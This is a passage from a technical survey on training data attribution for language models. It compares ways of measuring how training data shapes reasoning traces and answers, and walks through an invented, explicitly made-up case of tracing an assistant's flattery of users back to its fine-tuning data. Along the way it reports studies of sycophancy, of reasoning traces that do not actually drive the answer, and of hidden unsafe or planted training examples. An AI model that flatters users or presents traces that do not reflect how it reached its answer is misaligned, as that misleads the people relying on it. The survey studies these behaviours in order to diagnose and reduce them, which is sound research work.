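*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging the answer's conditional log-probability over sampled traces gives only a lower bound on its marginal log-probability. Averaging the answer's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. The gap can be large. If two equally likely traces give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the marginal log-probability is −0.80 but the average of the logs is −4.66, nearly all of it from the second trace. The gradient of the average log-probability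 also has a term for the choice of trace, which is easy to leave out by differentiating only the answer tokens.

### Procedural knowledge in pretraining data

Much of the later work on attributing reasoning builds on the study by Ruis and colleagues. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries per model. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both.

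A document's influence on one reasoning query correlated with its influence on others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Most pairs of factual queries showed no such correlation. Control queries that looked like the reasoning queries but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each query:

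| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Instead, they found procedures. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. They conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

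The measurement covered the whole completion, including the trace, and scores were divided by the completion's information content in nats. It is therefore unclear how much of the result is about the answer. For (7 − 4) * 7, the smaller model's completion begins "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". Much of the completion describes a procedure, so documents that describe procedures could rank highly even if the model had retrieved every number. Once the model has written "7 - 4 =", it probably assigns "3" a probability close to 1, so a document that states "7 - 4 = 3" would get little credit.

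The controls rule out similar questions as the cause of the correlation, but not similar ways of setting out the steps, because a query that needs no reasoning presumably doesn't produce a worked solution. Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the correlation to formatting, but most of it to the procedure.

There were also few complete answers to find. A search of a random part of the document sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries but a full answer for only one. Scoring "3" and "21" as separate queries would be a better test of retrieval. The marginal measurement would show whether the procedural documents made the right answer more likely or only made this way of writing it more likely.

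### Mathematics and code after fine-tuning

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning data with a method called Infra. It measures the average log-probability of correct responses to 100 questions. For a model that reasons at length, each log-probability jointly measures the reasoning trace and the final answer, so the score still mostly reflects the traces, even though only correct responses are included.

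**Whole examples.** They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 problems with long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Hard problems in both mathematics and code had the most influence on mathematics, while easy code problems had the most influence on code. They therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard code problems with easy ones, and retrained. As a check, they also did the reverse:

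| Accuracy, % | Original data | Hard maths, easy code | Easy maths, hard code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| MATH500 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.8 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

The doubling on AIME, a school mathematics competition, is a gain of only three problems, since each year's test has 30. The reverse swap also improved both AIME scores. The two swaps differ most clearly on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems.

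Kou and colleagues score a sentence in a training trace by deleting it and measuring how much the example's influence falls. Sentences that explore another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and code, although other researchers often dismiss them as overthinking. Positive influence alone doesn't show that these sentences are useful. If the measured responses also explore second approaches, training on such sentences will make those responses more likely whether or not it makes the model more accurate. Retraining without these passages gives better evidence. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench, but cutting the passages also shortened the training text.

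For mathematics, the most influential training tokens were connectives such as "Wait" and "Therefore". For code, they were mainly headings and syntax. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored highly. Kou and colleagues interpret these openings as helping the model start to reason, but a simpler explanation is that the measured responses open the same way. A marginal measurement would give no credit to an opening that was equally common in right and wrong outputs.

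*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano et al., 2025) comes closer to that contrast. It separates questions the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning from those it answered correctly only before, then scores each training example by its influence on the model's completions for each group. Dropping the 10% of examples that ranked worst for both groups gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 78.4% after dropping a random 10%. These results come from one training run per setting, and the chosen subset had no consistent advantage for training a different model. The right and wrong completions also answer different questions, so the comparison can pick up differences in topic. Comparing right and wrong completions for the same question would avoid this.

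One can also split a training trace into steps and ask which ones support its answer. *GRACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of the answer's loss, combined with the step's similarity to earlier steps. Training a small vision-language model on the best 20% of traces gave 108.8% of the average performance from training on the full dataset, compared with 101.4% for a random 20%. To save time, the method compares only the error signals at the model's last layer. Those signals depend directly on the tokens being predicted, so a step may score well partly because it contains the same digits as the answer.

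*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the steps of a distilled model to other models rather than to documents. It compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give to each step, then labels the step as coming from the teacher, the student or both. These labels can show that a habit came from the teacher, but not which training traces passed it on.

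### The answer after the model's own steps

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* measures the final answer in models retrained on different data. Each question starts from a number between 0 and 30 and applies three shifts, wrapping around at 31. For example, starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 in turn gives 6, 13 and 16. The model writes each intermediate number, always choosing the most likely one. The measurement is the log-probability the model assigns to the correct final number, given the intermediate numbers it wrote, averaged over all 31 starting numbers.

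This measurement resembles the conditional one, but each retrained model writes its own trace. If a model has never learned the first shift, it writes a wrong intermediate number, continues from there, and gives the correct answer a low probability. The measurement therefore does reflect how training data affects the trace.

The gradient of this measurement at the trained parameters misses effects that come through changes in the intermediate numbers. A tiny change in the parameters leaves the likeliest intermediate numbers the same, so the gradient is the same as for a fixed trace. In the largest version of the task, 24 removable groups of training data teach the first two shifts, and every model learns the third from background data. Given a correct second number, the final step needs only the third shift. Gradient attribution could therefore give all 24 groups scores near zero, even though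 a model trained without any of the groups that teach one of the first two shifts can't solve the problem. A datamodel fitted to the outcomes of retrained models avoids this error.

The task also shows why adding up scores can fail for reasoning. Three interchangeable groups teach each of the first two shifts. Let z_i be 1 if group i is in the training data and 0 if not. In the ideal case, the model can answer when

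[1 − (1−z₁)(1−z₂)(1−z₃)] · [1 − (1−z₄)(1−z₅)(1−z₆)] = 1

Removing one group has no effect as long as another group for the same shift remains. A linear datamodel can't represent this because it gives each group a fixed effect. A tensor network datamodel represents such interactions compactly. With 1,024 retrained models, the normalised prediction error was 0.67 for the linear datamodel, 0.26 for the best alternative without a tensor network, and 0.07 for the better of the two tensor network versions. The task was built to contain strong interactions, and the gains elsewhere were smaller and less consistent.

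### Traces that do not drive the answer

A model's answer may already be fixed before it writes any reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test for this by cutting the trace after each token and making the model answer immediately. They compute a divergence between the answer's probability after each cut and its probability after the full trace, then average over the cuts. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

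Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The importance of the reasoning trace fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the trace ended unimportant and too vague for another model to check, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

If the answer doesn't depend on the trace at all, then p(c | x, a) = p(c | x), and the trace gradients average to zero. The marginal gradient becomes

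∇log p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) ∇log p(a | x, c)

which is the average of the conditional gradients. The joint measurement would still rank documents mostly by their effect on the trace, and so by their effect on text that had no bearing on the answer. When the trace fully determines the answer, the opposite holds: the conditional gradient vanishes and all of the influence passes through the choice of trace. The marginal measurement is right in both cases, so it is the safest choice for a question about the answer.

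Most traces probably fall between these extremes. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) corrupted the claims in a chemistry model's traces about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. This made only 7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 2.3% when the researchers substituted synonyms. Swapping the whole trace changed about 30%. Documents that taught the model to write those claims may explain little about its answers, even where other parts of the trace matter.

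Checking whether a trace is valid doesn't show whether the model used it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on traces swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of familiar problems without ever writing a valid trace. The paper notes that useful reasoning may have taken place inside the model.

The cutting test can also help divide a trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the trace after each sentence to find where the model becomes confident in its eventual answer, and treats later steps as having no causal role. An analyst could report separate joint scores for the text before and after that point. The paper studies only traces in which reasoning improved the answer, so it can't show how often a trace makes no difference from the start.

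### Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning

When the reward depends only on the final answer, the policy gradient on a question points in the same direction as the marginal gradient for the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues use such policy gradients to choose training problems, so their target is close to the marginal measurement, apart from the approximations they make to reuse old outputs.

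By contrast, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* measures reasoning and final answers jointly, taking its validation gradient from the loss on reference solutions that include the reasoning. It discards rollouts with negative scores, meaning that their gradients point away from the validation gradient. Exact-match accuracy was 3 to 13 points higher than with standard training in all 15 combinations of model and dataset in its main results. The paper presents the score as a way to detect unfaithful reasoning, where a model reaches the right answer by a flawed route. But a sound solution written very differently from the reference solutions could also get a negative score. Rewriting the reference solutions in another style and checking whether the same rollouts still get negative scores would help to distinguish flawed reasoning from a difference in style.

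A long response can also dilute the signal from a few important tokens on the training side. In one of Nautiyal's models, the average log-probability of a rollout's text ranked rollouts with the planted nonsense word above those without it 72% of the time. Two scores that compared the whole rollout's gradient with the behaviour did so only 65% and 67% of the time, even though the gradient at the word aligned with the behaviour. A three-token answer at the end of a long trace is in much the same position, so it is worth separating the answer's gradient from the trace's when scoring rollouts as well as when building the query.

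## Testing whether the measurement captured the question

Any measurement function with a usable gradient produces a ranked list of training examples, and people can usually find a story that fits the top of the list. Testing the measurement takes several steps, which this section illustrates with an invented case and made-up numbers. A company fine-tunes a language model on 50,000 conversations, and the resulting assistant flatters its users, for instance by calling a weak poem beautiful. The company wants to know why.

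### 1. Write the counterfactual in one sentence

The sentence should specify what changes in the data, what stays the same in training, and which behaviour the analyst will score on which prompts. For the assistant, it could be: "If the company had fine-tuned the same base model without these 1,000 conversations, how much less flattering would the model's replies to requests for feedback be, on average over training runs?"

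Writing this down exposes some mismatches early. The question is about an average, but the loss on the reply about the poem covers only one text. The sentence also limits the search to fine-tuning data, which may be the wrong place to look. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at every major training stage. It concludes that sycophancy is usually well established before preference training begins, although Blank and colleagues saw one form of it grow sharply during that stage.

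Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and added a sentence in which someone endorses a wrong option. They measured the model's initial margin for the right option over the wrong one (the lead) and how much the added sentence reduces that margin (the push). The model can switch to the wrong option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model might have a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5, while its fine-tuned version has a lead of 3 and a push of 2. The user's claim moves the fine-tuned model more, but that model keeps its answer. Training data that only increased the lead would lower the rate of changed answers and appear to reduce sycophancy.

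Across 13 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already defers to claims in the prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. An analyst would therefore look for the sources of the two behaviours in different training data.

The counterfactual also has to say whether it concerns one particular model or any model trained in the same way. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

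E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The expectation is over random choices in training, such as the initialisation and data order. A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second. Fixing the random choices makes the second term zero, and the question becomes how this specific model would have turned out. A company that plans to retrain from scratch needs the average over those choices instead.

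### 2. Compare variation between datasets with variation between seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. If f differs as much between two runs with different seeds on the same data as between runs on different data, a few retrained models aren't enough to tell how the data affected f.

Two runs per dataset are enough for a rough check. Suppose the company trains on 20 random halves of its conversations, twice each, and a judge model scores the flattery in each assistant's replies from 0 to 10. The calculation follows Vary and colleagues:

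1. Take the variance between the two runs on each half and average it over the halves. This gives the noise in a single run, say 0.04.
2. Take the variance between the 20 averages, say 0.10.
3. An average of two runs still contains half the noise, so the data account for 0.10 − 0.04/2 = 0.08.

The noise-to-signal ratio λ is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, so the choice of data matters more than the seed. With R runs per subset, noise lowers the correlation between predicted and measured values by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). Multiplying the observed correlation by that factor, which is 1.12 here with R = 2, corrects for the noise.

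Using too few subsets also biases the rank correlation. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 retrained models for an LDS. Vary and colleagues remove the bias by replacing the Spearman correlation ρ̂ from M subsets with ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(M − 2), where τ̂ is Kendall's rank correlation. In one of their tests, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96.

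More runs will help if the check fails because the noise is large, but not if the data account for almost none of the variance. In that case, the measurement may be insensitive to the data, like the nearly constant log-probability of diffusion samples, or the random halves of the data may be too similar.

An average over seeds can also miss an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing a model from a distribution that depends on the data. In a small regression problem, they found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing another point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The usual LDS compares average effects, so finding the second point doesn't raise a method's score. They therefore propose versions that compare variances or whole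 distributions.

The company should also care about how much the score varies between runs, because it will release only one of the models. An average flattery score of 4 could mean that every run scores 4, or that half score 1 and half score 7.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpret the common complaint that influence functions fail to predict the effect of removing a single example and retraining. Removing one example shifts the distribution of outcomes so little that only many runs could reveal the change. Deleting one conversation and retraining once is therefore a very weak test of a score.

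### 3. Rank the data under two or three measurements

The company tries three measurements:

- the log-probability of the flattering reply about the poem;
- that log-probability minus the log-probability of a frank reply to the same user;
- the expected judge score over 200 prompts, using sampled replies with scores centred within each prompt.

Here is the average influence of four kinds of conversation. The units differ between columns, so only the order within a column matters.

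| | One reply | Flattering minus frank | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions of poems | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Replies that open with praise | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Replies that approve of bad plans | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blunt code reviews | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

When the measurement is the probability of a single reply, discussions of poems rank first because they make any text about poems more likely. The contrast cancels most of that effect, but it still depends on how one flattering reply opens. Only the judge average ranks approval of bad plans first.

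The company then compares the top 1,000 conversations under each measurement. Chance would give an overlap of 2%. The single reply and the judge average share 6%, and the contrast and the judge average share 35%. Whether 35% is low depends on how much a single measurement's ranking changes between seeds. If two seeds share 60% of their top conversations under the judge average, the contrast does pick out different data. If they share only 35%, the two measurements agree about as well as two seeds of the same measurement.

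Stability is a concern because *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the data order changed. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and four kinds of arithmetic data, then used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens.

The calculation overflowed over a full run of 30,518 steps because the tracked gradient grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³. Clipping the gradient kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Scores for short stretches of training were much better, with a median LDS of at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows in a larger model.

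Yet when Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, scores for the same blocks had a rank correlation of −0.01 to 0.09 across runs. A list of top blocks could therefore be almost perfectly accurate for one run and useless for another. The pattern by kind of data did repeat, with worked examples and simple sums such as "88 * 2 = 176" consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

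In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more stable rankings using EK-FAC and a measurement averaged over 300 prompts. Two OLMo 2 models of different sizes shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 training examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why the rankings were more stable. An analyst can check whether rankings are stable in a given case by scoring the data with a second seed, and can report kinds of data if the individual examples change.

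### 4. Change the data, retrain and score the behaviour

The analyst should measure both f and the original behaviour in the retrained models, using held-out prompts for the behaviour. The change in f tests the attribution method's predictions, while the change in behaviour tests whether f was a good surrogate. An LDS only tests the predictions of f, so a high LDS doesn't show that f tracks the behaviour.

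In the smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained, scores for short windows predicted changes in loss with an LDS of 0.61 to 0.93. Before the model's main gain in ability, the number of problems it solved changed by only a few over the same windows.

Their deletion experiment shows the opposite danger. Worked examples had average scores near zero, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks cancelled. But when the researchers withheld all of them for eight passes over the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. Withholding the simple sums left it at 126. (The worked examples use the same format as the test, so the model may have failed to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.)

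Luo and colleagues studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their measurement function was the average log-probability per token of 300 short abstentions, and their outcome was the share of unanswerable test questions on which a judge model decided that the assistant had abstained. They ranked 64,000 training examples, then retrained four models after deleting or doubling the weight of the 1,600 examples at each end. Neither change reliably worked better than the same change to random examples, and sometimes abstention moved in the wrong direction.

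They then kept the prompts and replaced the responses with stock abstentions. This worked much better:

| Abstention rate, % | No change | Random rewritten | Top rewritten | Bottom rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

The random column is essential because teaching a model to abstain on any 1,600 prompts might have had the same effect. The highly ranked prompts were clearly ones where a new response makes a difference. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't confirm the influence scores, which predict the effect of reweighting the original responses.

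The choice of test prompts also matters. The 300 abstentions mostly concerned questions with no known answer or a false premise, and the gains were largest on those questions. On questions that only lacked context, rewriting influential examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones, so the measurement had captured something narrower than abstention in general.

Behaviours close to the one under study are also worth scoring. When Luo and colleagues applied the method to refusing harmful requests, rewriting the top examples as refusals improved several safety scores, but the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

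In Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with responses from a larger Gemini model. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date had almost no effect on this behaviour, but replacing those responses with ones from another dataset removed it.

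The measurement is unlikely to be at fault here, because the researchers directly counted expressions of doubt in replies to 800 prompts. They suggest that the remaining data were still enough to produce the behaviour. Replacing responses also adds evidence against the behaviour, so a successful replacement shows that those prompts can control it but doesn't show that the original responses were necessary.

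### 5. Compare with random choice, word search and a classifier

The random-removal baseline shows the effect of losing any data, the BM25 baseline shows how far shared words explain the result, and the classifier baseline shows whether someone could have found the same data by reading it.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods with such baselines on several tasks in *DATE-LM*, and no method was best on all of them. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores below are for a model with 1 billion parameters. They summarise precision and recall, and a perfect ranking scores 1. LESS is a gradient-similarity method.

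| | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

A refusal of a toxic request shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a toxic reply, so a measurement based on the toxic reply alone can easily fail to distinguish them. A sensible next step would be to subtract the log-probability of a refusal of the same request. The classifier's high score also needs careful interpretation, because a method can do well on the task by recognising unsafe text, and the misalignment experiments of Paulo and colleagues showed that the worst-looking examples aren't always the most damaging.

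Changing the test reversed the ranking of methods in the fact-tracing task. BM25 and activation similarity had often scored highest on earlier benchmarks, where the supporting documents shared words with the query. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in those documents, for example Microsoft with Google, to reduce this overlap. For the same small model, BM25 then found 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 58% for gradient similarity.

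One random control isn't enough. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on three random selections of data, its scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, ranged from 59.4 to 60.9. LESS, which used 11 times the compute, scored 60.0, higher than one of the random selections and lower than the other two.

### 6. Work out what failed

The company now retrains its assistant five times for each change to the data. It scores flattery on kinds of requests that it left out of the query, such as feedback on job applications and songs. The differences between the average scores have a standard error of about 0.13.

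| Change to 1,000 conversations | Log-probability of the poem reply | Flattery on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −60 | 5.0 |
| Remove at random | −60 | 5.0 |
| Remove top by BM25 | −66 | 4.9 |
| Remove top by the single reply | −70 | 4.9 |
| Remove top by the contrast | −65 | 4.5 |
| Remove top by the judge average | −61 | 4.0 |
| Remove top by a flattery classifier | −62 | 4.3 |
| Rewrite at random | −61 | 4.2 |
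| Rewrite top by the judge average | −63 | 2.5 |

The attribution method worked for the single reply. Removing the conversations it ranked highest made that reply much less likely, and had a larger effect than removing the ones found by word search. Flattery hardly changed, so the problem was the measurement.

Other failures point elsewhere:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| f changes as predicted, but the behaviour doesn't | Measurement |
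| The behaviour changes on the query's prompts but not on new ones | Measurement, because its prompts are too narrow |
| f varies with the data, but the scores don't predict how | Estimator |
| The top examples change completely with the seed | Estimator noise, or causes that differ between runs |
| Removal changes neither f nor the behaviour, but replacing the responses changes both | Intervention |
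| Rewriting random examples works just as well | Intervention, because the new text does the work whichever examples it replaces |

A removal that does no better than chance, as with the deletions by Luo and colleagues, is the hardest result to interpret because any of the three could be responsible. Luo and colleagues' rewriting results make a worthless ranking unlikely, but they leave open whether deletion changed the log-probability of the abstentions without changing behaviour, or changed neither. Measuring that log-probability in the models retrained after deletion would show which happened. Planting a known cause, as in the controlled corpora for grammar, would also help.

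Approving of bad plans contributes more to the assistant's flattery than praising poems does, and removing the 1,000 conversations with the highest scores on the judge average lowers flattery by a fifth. The classifier achieves 70% of that reduction and needs no gradients, so it may be good enough for routine filtering. Rewriting halves the flattery, but rewriting random conversations produces about a third of that drop. Most of the flattery remains after removal, and the company can't tell from these runs whether it comes from the other 49,000 conversations or from the base model. Scoring the base model on the same prompts would be the next step.
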